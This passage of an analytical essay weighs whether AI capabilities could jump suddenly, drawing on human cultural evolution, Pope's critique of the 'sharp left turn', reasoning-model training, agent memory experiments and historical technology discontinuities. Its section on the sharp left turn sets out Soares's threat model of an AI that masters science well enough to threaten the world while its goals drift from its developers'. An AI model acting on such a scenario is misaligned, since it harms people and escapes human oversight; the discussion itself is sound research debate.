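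A commenter replied that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. A young beaver that inherits a dam does not inherit an explanation of how rivers flood. On this view, the important question is whether people pass on more new knowledge than is lost when they die.

This would be a threshold like the one in a nuclear pile. A skill dies out if each person who has it passes it on to 0.9 others on average, and spreads if the number is 1.1. Skills are lost when the people who hold them die, much as neutrons are lost from a pile. The critic's alternative to Pope's story is a similar event, in which ideas began to spread from brain to brain fast enough to sustain themselves. In this account, culture then became a second evolutionary search, faster than the genetic one, and it found fire, language and the division of labour.

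The critic accepts that language may have been decisive but counts this against Pope, because language might be a single discovery rather than a wider channel. In an imaginary world, an ape could cast a spell that raises its fitness by half by repeating one particular string of 128 bits, about as long as sixteen typed characters. The apes could always have remembered and repeated the string, but none had come across it. Such a change could be much more abrupt than a gradual increase in how much parents teach.

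These stories are hard to tell apart by looking at people today. Human children absorb far more from adults than young chimpanzees do, but that may be a result of culture instead of its cause. Roughly ten thousand generations have lived in societies where learning from others was an advantage, so selection had a long time to improve the ability. Selection also made chihuahuas very unlike wolves, so their loyalty today doesn't show that their ancestors had a latent capacity for it.

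Part of the disagreement comes from using "culture" to mean two things. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) distinguishes culture in general, which many animals have, from cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on earlier inventions until people can do things that none of them could have invented alone. A review discussed in *Complexity and technological evolution* found the evidence for cumulative culture inconclusive in chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, macaques and crows. So the critic is right that other animals pass things on, but Pope may still be right that little of it builds up. Even then, Pope's arithmetic cannot explain what made culture build up in humans, and Pope's conclusion about AI depends on knowing that.

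### Whether selection favoured culture earlier

Alexander illustrated the gap with a company that had no sales department. Paul Christiano has a different explanation for why the gap stayed open so long, which Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes and examines in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. There might therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at all three but have not spread through the population. When circumstances changed and these abilities became useful, they could improve quickly.

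He gives two reasons why selection could fail to favor something so valuable. Selection can't favor skills on the basis that they will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from teaching others, even if their group gains a great deal. Progress could then be smooth in the things selection favored and very abrupt in technology.

One defender of Christiano compares this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra late, to understand relativity, and learns it quickly because of long practice with mathematics. The physicist's skill in algebra would jump suddenly, without a similar jump in physics. Calling the late start an oversight would be odd, because learning algebra was never the physicist's goal.

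AI Impacts makes the same objection to using human evolution as evidence for a jump in AI. The group thinks it is unclear whether humans were disproportionately better than earlier hominids in their short-term ability to survive and get along with others. There are now about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, but most human population growth came after farming, when culture had been accumulating for a very long time. The difference in population is therefore weak evidence of how much the first steps towards culture helped the individuals who took them.

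Ngo is only partly convinced by Christiano. He considers three explanations for why no other species has advanced cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's probability |
|---|---|
| The skills are not very useful to a species with weaker general and social abilities | 40% |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% |
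| The skills are too complex for such a species to acquire | 15% |

The second explanation is Christiano's. In its favour, Ngo notes that language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, that speakers can lie, and that listeners may never return the favour. He also finds it plausible that chimpanzees could acquire useful cultural skills if people bred them for it over a few thousand years. Against it, he points out that many animals help one another at a cost to themselves. This behaviour can start among relatives and spread from there, and language may have begun the same way. He asks why an even more useful form of early culture could not get past these obstacles if helping others could.

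The first explanation would mean that a jump was built into the problem. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, and the skill disappears at the first failure. The expected number of attempts up to and including that failure is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

This is 10 when $p$ is 90 per cent, 20 when it is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 99 per cent. Culture would therefore suddenly become worth having for a species whose memory and attention improve steadily. One reader objected that skills differ in difficulty. Catching a fish may become teachable long before building a house does, so the number of teachable skills could rise smoothly even if each one becomes teachable suddenly. Ngo accepted this but thought accurate copying matters more when one skill depends on another, as happens in cumulative culture.

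To distinguish between the explanations, Ngo proposes a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking they would not. Without results from such an experiment, the probabilities in the table are educated guesses, as Ngo says.

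Larger brains are the other obvious candidate for explaining human success. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the view that the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95 per cent of their DNA, hints at a threshold in general intelligence. On this view, adding a final component can make a system far more capable. If the difference is mainly in brain size, a modest increase had an enormous effect. AI Impacts replies that humans may owe their success more to what groups can do with language than to cleverer individuals. It would take the argument more seriously if individual people were radically better than apes at mental tasks that selection had favoured in both.

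### Models of bursts in toolmaking

Archaeologists often describe prehistoric technology as changing little for long periods, with sudden bursts in between. They have usually explained the bursts by a change in climate, in the brain or in which people lived in a region. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, built a computer model that produces bursts without any of these changes.

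In the model, a fixed number of people occasionally make a "lucky leap", such as the first fishing net. Each leap makes up to twenty further tools worth inventing, such as a weight to sink the net or a similar net for catching animals on land. People can also combine a new tool with older ones, and some of the combinations are useful. If there are $N$ people, each with a chance $P$ of a leap per time step, each leap brings $L$ related tools on average, and a share $q$ of combinations is useful, then after $T$ steps the expected number of tools is

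$$PNT + PLNT + \tfrac{1}{2}(PN)^2 q\,T^2.$$

This simple version assumes that people work out the consequences of each leap at once and never forget a tool. In one example, a population of a hundred makes a leap every five steps, each leap leads to 10.5 related tools, and a fifth of combinations are useful. The population has 270 tools after 100 steps and 6,300 after 1,000. Combinations make up 15 per cent of the tools after 100 steps and 63 per cent after 1,000. Invention speeds up simply because there are more tools to combine, as in the tinkering model of Koppl and colleagues.

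If related inventions follow soon after each leap, the number of tools rises in steps with flat stretches between them, but if they come nearly as slowly as the leaps themselves, the number rises smoothly.

People in the full model can also forget tools, and when they forget the original invention, they lose every tool that depended on it. Knowledge that few people share is especially easy to lose. Kolodny and colleagues simulated a group of 100 people in which ten knew every tool and the rest knew only half. This group kept about as many tools as a group of fewer than 75 people who shared all their knowledge.

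A population with more tools has more to forget, so losses eventually match gains and the number of tools levels off. *Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) presents a later version of the model in which a few rare inventions change this level. Some, such as a better way of getting food, increase the population by 20 to 60 per cent. Others, such as writing, reduce the rate of forgetting by 10 to 50 per cent. In the simplest case, the level is proportional to the square of the population and inversely proportional to the rate of forgetting. A population 50 per cent larger would keep 2.25 times as many tools, and halving the rate of forgetting would double the number.

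The potters, by contrast, never lose any knowledge they have gained. If people keep forgetting in proportion to what they know, better transmission produces a burst of progress and then another plateau. Lasting acceleration requires people to keep finding inventions that raise the plateau.

The number of tools grew very differently in two runs of the 2016 model with identical settings. It rose in distinct steps in one run, where the rare inventions happened to come far apart, and fairly smoothly in the other, where they came closer together. A burst of new tools in the archaeological record is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change in the brain. The model does not rule out such a change, however, and Kolodny and colleagues expect that culture, genes and environment all played a part.

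### Three million years of cutting edge

The sharp edges of stone tools are one of the few things archaeologists can measure in the same way across nearly all of human prehistory. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (2026) estimates that the Oldowan, an early tradition of simple flaked stones, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for breaks in the dates of African Oldowan sites and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had ever lost the craft and had to reinvent it. They had therefore probably been passing on some of their skills for three million years, which makes it harder to believe that such transfer alone set off rapid progress.

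Toolmakers improved very slowly for most of that time, at least in how much cutting edge they got from a stone. Muller and Clarkson's *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates* (2016) reports experiments in which modern stoneworkers used eight prehistoric techniques. Oldowan techniques yielded an average of 16.07 millimetres of cutting edge per gram of stone, Middle Palaeolithic techniques 21.23, and those of the Upper Palaeolithic and later 24.22, a total gain of about 50 per cent. The increase after the Middle Palaeolithic is not statistically significant, and it is based on only six trials of the latest techniques.

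The change from the Middle to the Upper Palaeolithic matters most here, because people used to call it a revolution. It happened close to the time when modern humans spread widely across Europe and Asia, about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and Neanderthals disappeared. In *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024) measured more than 5,000 stone pieces from five rock shelters in southern Jordan. The eight collections date from about 69,000 to 15,000 years ago. Four of the sites lie within two kilometres of one another and the fifth is 14 kilometres away, so the toolmakers had much the same stone. The researchers traced the outline of each piece from a photograph, left out the blunt parts and compared the length of its sharp edge with its weight.

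Edge per gram fell at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, and the two collections from that phase had the lowest values of all eight. It should have risen then if a revolution in toolmaking had launched the spread of modern humans. The large increase came in the next phase, around 38,000 years ago or somewhat earlier, when toolmakers began to produce many small, thin blades less than 12 millimetres wide. Edge per gram rose again after that, but by less. Of the 28 possible pairs of collections, 21 differed significantly, and all 21 fitted this pattern.

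Kadowaki and colleagues warn against treating edge per gram as a measure of progress in general. Big, heavy pieces waste stone, but people who often move camp can carry them and resharpen them many times. Hunting weapons, bone tools and ornaments changed at other times. The study also covers one small region, and with only two collections from each phase it cannot show whether the increase took a century or several thousand years. It is good evidence against the idea that a single package of inventions arrived all at once and enabled humans to spread across Eurasia, but not against smaller jumps in particular techniques.

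### A long acceleration with bursts

The whole record looks more like a long acceleration than a single jump. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts the earliest evidence of cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began to make tools that are very hard to learn just by watching, such as spears with stone tips. Even the later date is more than 100,000 years before farming. Kolodny and colleagues note that the main divisions of the Stone Age get shorter, from about three million years for the Lower Palaeolithic to 255,000 for the Middle and 40,000 for the Upper.

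Part of this acceleration may be an illusion. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals, and Perreault found that shorter intervals make change look faster. Gaps in the record can also make a gradual change look like a burst. But neither effect could account for cities, writing and modern industry, so the actual rate of change must also have increased greatly.

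The timing of human progress fits poorly with the simplest version of Pope's account. If culture had moved 100,000 times as fast as genes as soon as people could pass on a small share of their learning, each generation would have made as much progress as genetic evolution makes in two million years. Yet *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago and began to farm only about 12,000 years ago, after some 96 per cent of its history to date. Pope could plausibly answer that people passed on a far smaller share at first, and that the share grew with language, larger populations and eventually writing. But his account would then describe a gradual rise in how much people passed on, perhaps with a few sharp steps, instead of one sudden release.

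## Whether AI training hides a similar gap

Even if human culture grew gradually, AI developers might be wasting a fast learning process. For this to be true, some process in AI must learn much faster than ordinary training, and most of what it learns must be lost.

### The sharp left turn

Developers train a language model by giving it text and measuring how badly it predicts what comes next. A program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. In the version of the sharp left turn that Pope criticises, this slow process eventually builds a second learner inside the model. The inner learner then gains abilities much faster than training can add them, just as human civilisation developed much faster than genetic evolution.

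The fast inner learner comes from Pope's restatement, and Soares's own claim in *A central AI alignment problem* is broader. He expects some team to eventually train an AI that copes very well with situations unlike any in its training. It could then master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. It would probably need no special training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares thinks the AI could get there by redesigning itself but would not have to, since people far outstrip other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

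He also expects alignment, the match between an AI's goals and its developers' intentions, to fail at the same moment. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable moves an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. This claim and the one about speed could each be true without the other.

Soares bases the claim about speed mainly on the example of humans. He points out that humans, with their machines, sharply changed the trends in how fast and how high animals fly and how much they carry. But people have outflown birds only in the last few centuries, after some 300,000 years with much the same brains. His examples therefore fit an explanation based on accumulated culture at least as well as one based on a new kind of mind. He mentions this objection but chooses not to argue it.

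### Pope's three conditions

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that an AI developer could repeat evolution's case only by doing three things:

1. Deliberately build a separate and obvious inner learner, whose own training target makes no mention of human values.
2. Give the inner learner about a billion times as much optimization, or search for improvements, as the outer process.
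3. Let the inner learner run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

In human evolution the inner learner is the brain, and natural selection can't intervene when a person learns something that will leave them with fewer children. Pope compares an AI developer who copied this arrangement to a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps.

He thinks nobody will do it, mainly because it would waste so much computing power. A developer who imitated evolution would divide the available computing power among millions of tiny models, delete each one after it had learned, and then change the design slightly and start again. Developers actually put most of their computing power for training into one big model. OpenAI, for example, could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1/1,000 to 1/10,000 as much computing power. Researchers have also tried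 nesting one learning process inside another. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process as in the outer one, far less than a billion times as much, and later researchers got about the same results after removing nearly all of the inner process.

Pope also doubted that OpenAI used as much computing in total to tune GPT-4 as it did for the final training run. That guess looks too low given OpenAI's spending in a later year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. This is not a direct test of Pope's guess, because much of that work was not tuning. But even if the other 90 per cent had been wasted and OpenAI could recover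 all of it, its final runs would have had ten times as much computing. That is a large gain, but a hundred million times smaller than the one Pope attributes to evolution. Part of it has also carried over already, because OpenAI's researchers remember what they learned from their experiments.

### Reusing the computing of earlier models

Developers do seem to repeat one of evolution's mistakes, since they usually train each new model from scratch. Pope grants this but thinks it matters little, because each leading model uses several times as much computing as the last. If the newest model uses an amount $C$, and each model uses $k$ times as much as its predecessor, then all the earlier models together used

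$$\frac{C}{k} + \frac{C}{k^2} + \frac{C}{k^3} + \dots = \frac{C}{k-1}.$$

Perfect reuse would add this amount to the newest model's computing. The last column below compares the gain, on a logarithmic scale, with the usual increase from one model to the next.

| Growth per model ($k$) | Computing of all earlier models, as a share of the newest | Gain from perfect reuse, in usual steps |
|---|---|---|
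| 3 | 50% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.002 |

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 100 times as much computing to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT as the one before, although GPT-5 broke the pattern. Reuse becomes more valuable when growth slows. If ten successive models used the same amount of computing, the first nine would together have used nine times as much as the tenth. But with steady growth, reuse would increase the computing behind each model only once, after which it would again grow by a factor of $k$ with each model.

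Computing is also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. Successive models train on much of the same text, so their knowledge overlaps heavily, like the potters' notebooks about the same clay. This makes reuse even less valuable than the table suggests. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everything that models work out after training, while people are using them.

### Whether the conditions are too strict

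Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Pope requires far too much. He argues that an inner learner matters even if no developer built it on purpose, and that it doesn't need a billionfold advantage if it is better at making the improvements that count. In his view, supervision also doesn't protect anyone if the supervisor can't control the system it supervises.

Pope replied that his conditions were for a jump with the same cause as the human one, and that other kinds of jump might need something else. He had already described two ways AI could still take off quickly, by contributing to AI research or by seeking out training data that would give it new abilities. To get better at bioengineering, for example, an AI might run and analyse biological experiments much faster than people do. Mowshowitz thinks both are very similar to people teaching their children, which Pope believes caused the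 human jump. Pope sees a moderate similarity for training data, but expects a smaller jump because there is no huge stock of wasted learning to make use of.

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether the human example is evidence at all. Mowshowitz argues that if civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, people would surely expect smoother progress from AI, so the faster history that really happened must be some evidence against smooth progress. Pope replies that humans would almost certainly have leapt ahead whether or not learning systems generally tend to do so. Even without such a tendency, he thinks, culture was bound to make use of a great deal of learning that had previously been wasted. Since the leap was equally likely either way, it supports neither side.

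The reasoning is valid, but it requires high confidence in the cultural explanation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a general tendency towards sudden jumps, and that such a tendency would make a human leap certain. If the leap was also certain without the tendency, the estimate stays at 20 per cent. If the leap had only an even chance without it, the estimate should rise to 33 per cent. The slow and uneven record of prehistoric technology makes it hard to be nearly certain that Pope's explanation is right, so human evolution probably provides a little evidence for sudden jumps.

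### The whole world as the outer process

One commenter argued that the world as a whole already meets Pope's conditions, even if no single developer does. The commenter treats each company's training run as an inner learner and the competition between companies as the outer process. In that competition, companies copy the methods that do best on tests, and investors fund more of the same. Far more optimization happens inside the training runs than in the competition, and some companies may let a run finish before they test the model thoroughly.

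Pope replied that he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than any previous developer. The commenter thought this missed the point, because a training run could produce an importantly new ability for other reasons, such as a better algorithm. Pope agreed that such causes were more likely, but they would be different from the cause in evolution.

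Pope has the better of this exchange, I think, on the narrow question of whether training runs repeat the human case.

 

AI companies already carry over much of what they learn from one training run to the next, because they copy one another's published methods, hire one another's staff and study one another's products. Animals before culture passed on very little of what they learned. The commenter's point about better algorithms still holds, but it supports a jump that doesn't depend on previously wasted learning.

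### Byrnes on open-ended learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model for AI training. He prefers to compare the human genome to the code a programmer writes, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. But he still expects something like a sharp left turn.

In Byrnes's account, people built science and technology from nothing because, unlike chimpanzees, they could come up with new ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without limit. When he wrote his review, he thought that released AI systems could not do all three together to any appreciable degree either, but that later ones would. The change might come in a single training run, if somebody trains a model from scratch with a better learning method and its abilities keep rising. He would bet on a more gradual transition, perhaps over a couple of years.

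He also rejects the idea that the human change was a single event when culture began. If a designer of early humans returned after 100,000 years, modern life would astonish her, and after another 100,000 years she would be even more surprised.

Pope sees tighter limits on how far an AI can teach itself. Suppose a model produces many answers, a checker keeps the best ones, and developers train the next model on those. They can repeat this for as long as the checker can tell better answers from worse ones. The rules of chess always determine who won, and a program can check a mathematical proof, so the cycle can go a long way in those fields. For most scientific theories or military strategies, no easy and reliable check exists, and the checker's scores eventually stop tracking quality. Much of Pope's disagreement with Byrnes is therefore about whether AI can learn to judge ideas in any field,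 as Byrnes thinks people can.

Another commenter suspected that AI has an overhang of human culture. Past some threshold of understanding, a model might suddenly get far more out of everything people have written, because it could tell which parts were good. Someone replied that if developers already use weaker models to filter training data, they will get much of this benefit before any model reaches the threshold.

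### Reasoning models

Pope published his argument in April 2023, before developers released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and a program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. In a later discussion of Pope's post, one reader asked another whether very long chains of thought on hard problems largely met Pope's conditions.

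AI training methods differ greatly in how much feedback they give a model. In ordinary training on text, a model gets a correction for every token, which is a word or part of one. In reinforcement learning, it may write a million tokens and then receive only a signal of success or failure, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that reinforcement learning reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

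But reinforcement learning also differs from evolution in ways that support Pope's argument. An animal's experiences can't change the genes it passes on, whereas the training program uses the text of each attempt to adjust the model's weights. The model then begins its next attempt with the adjusted weights instead of starting over as a newborn animal does. Developers can also read the chain of thought and reward or penalise what it contains, at least while models reason in ordinary language.

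Reasoning models therefore weaken Pope's claim that nobody would find such a lopsided process worth running. They are weaker evidence against his claim that no large amount of learning is being wasted, but there is an obvious place to look for such waste, because these models learn only from the result of a long attempt. Finding a way to learn from every step might make training far more efficient.

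Reinforcement learning may also have produced a burst of progress for the simpler reason that developers started out using very little of it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord calculates from OpenAI's test results that developers typically need 10,000 times more of this training to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. He thinks such large increases were possible only because of the low starting point. If so, the early gains resemble a cleared backlog. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that there is little data on how this training scales, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

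### What a model loses when a session ends

A model in use is the closest present-day match to animals before culture. Its weights normally stay fixed, and it keeps track of its work through its context, the text it can currently take into account. The context is usually lost when the session ends. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, may spend an hour working out how a company's database is organised and have to start again the next day.

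Developers can save some of this by keeping records of past attempts in the context, storing notes elsewhere or training the experience into the weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared keeping records with training the weights. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a simulated laboratory. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

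With no memory, the model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Keeping past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6 per cent. With these attempts available, the model did not have to look things up again, but it often skipped checks that the new task required. Reinforcement learning restored some of these checks.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried training a model to learn from every step of an attempt. They gave a copy of the model a successful attempt, or feedback on a failed one, and trained the original to match the copy's predictions token by token. This kind of method might recover what reinforcement learning wastes, but it had mixed effects in their experiment. One experiment with a small model can't show that the approach will fail elsewhere.

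Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested larger models in six fields, from software engineering to poker. They compared each system's average score with experience, $r_1$, with its score when it started every problem afresh, $r_0$, and divided the gain by the most it could have gained:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_{\max} - r_0}.$$

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4 per cent. A dedicated memory system running on GPT-5.4 achieved 8.6 per cent and cost about twice as much to run. In one test, agents answered 40 questions about a database with confusing names, and the testers renamed its tables and changed its formats halfway through. Agents often kept relying on early, mistaken assumptions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Some systems gained almost nothing from earlier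 experience when conditions changed, which is a serious weakness if knowledge is to build up over time.

### Sharing memories between agents

Agents can share what they learn through a common store of notes, much as people do by telling others. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such a store on 97 simulated bank customers' requests. Each agent could search about 700 policy documents, and after each conversation it wrote a short rule for later use. It then tried the same requests again, four times in all.

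The agent, running on Mistral Large, succeeded 1.6 times as often as an agent with no memory when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it also received the correct actions after a failure. It solved 22 of the 84 requests that the agent without memory never solved. With the same kind of correction, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

Mistral Large also gained 22.4 percentage points from reading Claude's notes, while Claude gained 6.6 points from reading Mistral's. So a weaker model can benefit a good deal from a stronger model's notes without being retrained.

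These gains probably overstate what shared memory would do on unfamiliar work. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and their agents got the same requests more than once, sometimes after seeing the right answer. Mirtaheri and colleagues' results are better evidence of transfer because their model faced a new task each time. Earlier researchers found that a model sometimes did worse with another model's notes than with none, because the notes contained habits that suited only the model that wrote them. Others found that agents lost 60 per cent of the facts in their context when software compressed it to save space.

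### Putting experience into the weights

Notes take up space in the context, and an agent has to find the right one at the right time. Knowledge in the weights avoids both problems, but new training can damage what a model already knows. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence and checked whether they could still use the earlier ones. Models can often recite a new fact more easily than they can reason with it. The probabilities a model gave to different words sometimes still reflected a fact that no longer showed in its answers. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve knowledge the model still has.

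*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and building two loops around it. An inner loop updates stored knowledge as the agent works, and an outer loop improves the rules for managing that knowledge. The design deliberately includes an inner learner of the kind Pope thought developers would avoid, but this one is meant to keep what it learns, so it would close the gap rather than recreate it.

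Developers can also pass experience to the next model by training it on the answers or reasoning of earlier ones. Pope saw this becoming popular in 2023 and considered it the closest parallel in AI to human culture. He expected it to run into limits without new experiments, since a model can't learn much about an unfamiliar subject by rewriting what it has already learned. The practice also makes a sudden jump less likely, because developers pass on some of each generation's work before anyone perfects the method.

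### Whether better memory has caused a jump

None of these experiments found a jump in overall AI progress. In the most favourable tests, memory multiplied success rates by about 1.6 to 2.6, all within narrow sets of tasks. These gains are useful, but they don't show how much of its learning a model keeps, because the number of tasks a remembered fact helps solve can range from none to many.

Researchers have also noticed the gap. In 2023 they were already giving agents written reflections on their past failures, and many have built memory systems since. Because so many people are trying to exploit the gap, better memory will probably arrive gradually, as Christiano would expect, unless all the partial methods share a flaw that one discovery removes.

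The size of the possible gain is harder to judge, because computing is a poor guide to it. If a developer's models used ten times as much computing in service as in training, and kept everything they learned in service, the total computing behind their knowledge would rise only elevenfold. But a model in use can learn things that were in none of its training data, such as the result of a new experiment. If millions of copies shared such discoveries at once, each could start from what all the others had found. Pope's calculation about reused training does not rule this out.

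Existing tests are also too short to show whether such knowledge would build on itself. Most follow an agent through a few dozen related problems, enough for it to learn to navigate a database but too few for a long chain of discoveries, each made possible by the last. A better test would let a large group of agents share what they learn over months and measure whether they improve faster at the end than at the beginning.

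## What the history of technology shows

AI is too young a field for its record to show how often a faster method makes progress jump. AI Impacts spent several years searching the longer records of older technologies for sudden advances, partly to judge how likely one is in AI.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced in a sudden jump by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering rewards for good examples, and searching online for pictures of abrupt graphs. Its researchers then looked for historical data on something each technology should have changed, and they usually had several options. For example, a new cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs, or how many workers get hurt. The researchers chose largely based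 on what data they could find. They left around fifty suggestions unexamined or unfinished.

The researchers also had to judge whether each earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential curve, and this choice can greatly affect the result. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere examined record times for travelling around the Earth, which Yuri Gagarin cut to 108 minutes in 1961. Gagarin's flight was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts equally.

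AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), which the group updated until 2020, lists ten events that each clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Five more were clear jumps of between ten and a hundred years, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa in measures of height. Another 48 stood out from earlier trends, but those trends were too irregular or poorly recorded for anyone to be sure the events were real jumps.

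Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 32 per cent of the 38 trends contained at least one large, clear jump. This is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the group was looking for jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1 per cent per decade. Jumps still accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in the data, close to Christiano's guess of 10 per cent for algorithms. Grace had expected jumps to be rarer.

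The yearly rate of jumps could be too high or too low. The sample came from a search for jumps, which raises the rate, but some trends include long stretches of history in which little changed, and most of the jumps came after 1800. A modern technology may therefore be more likely to jump in a given year than the average suggests, even if fewer technologies jump than the sample suggests.

### Where the ten largest jumps came from

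The speed argument depends on jumps that come from transfer. Some of the ten events fit this description, but most have other explanations. The causes given below are partly a matter of judgement.

| Event | What jumped | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Willingness to build something huge |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Willingness to build something huge |
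| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Method already in use on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | Method already in use on land |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | Unusual military goal |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Faster-improving method reached the necessary range |
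| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | New theory of design and a valuable site |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | New physical principle and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | Faster-improving method reached the necessary range |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | New class of materials |

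The transatlantic telegraph cables are the clearest cases of transfer. People were already sending messages by wire on land, while messages across the Atlantic still went by ship and took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the first cable 2,085 years ahead of the earlier trend and the second 1,335 years ahead. The figures are so large because ships had been getting faster very slowly.

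The first cable failed within weeks, and it was useful only for short messages. It took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. A measure that includes how much people can send gives a very different result. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a system carries per second by the distance the information travels, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

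The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic averaged about four times the speed of the fastest regular liner. Aircraft had been improving much faster than ships for sixteen years, but none had been able to fly the roughly 1,600 miles required, so their speed had made no difference to the Atlantic record. Grace estimates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft would have been only about six years ahead of the ships if it had been able to cross at its top speed.

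In the earlier example of two competing methods, people switched as soon as the new one caught up, after nine years, and saw no jump. A barrier like the Atlantic can cause a jump by delaying the switch. Suppose something keeps the new method out until year 15. By then the old method is at 130 and the new one is at 190, so switching gains 60 points at once, or 30 years of progress at the old pace of 2 points a year. Each further year of delay adds another five years of progress to the jump.

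Intercontinental missiles passed a similar barrier. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must go extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to be much faster than aircraft. It cut the journey between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that anyone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump, even though it could not be predicted from earlier record times for crossing the Atlantic.

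Four of the ten events therefore look like skew followed by transfer. But all four concern crossing the Atlantic, where a method is useless until it can go the whole way, so they are closer to one case than to four independent ones. The new methods also carried messages and passengers across faster without making the older ships any faster.

The *Great Eastern* has a different explanation. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, built it while shipbuilders were changing from wood to metal, and it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Metal may have made a ship that size possible. Other builders could use metal too, but they had little reason to copy Brunel because the ship lost money for years and apparently never filled its holds. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899.

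AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend, which it estimates by assuming exponential growth in the size of Royal Navy warships. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The calculation can't show which curve a careful observer in 1858 should have expected to continue.

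The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells about 25 miles high. The previous record that Grace found was about one mile. The gun's shells carried a small payload, its barrels wore out quickly, and it could hit nothing smaller than a city, but it was meant to frighten people. Armies could perhaps have built something similar earlier but had no reason to.

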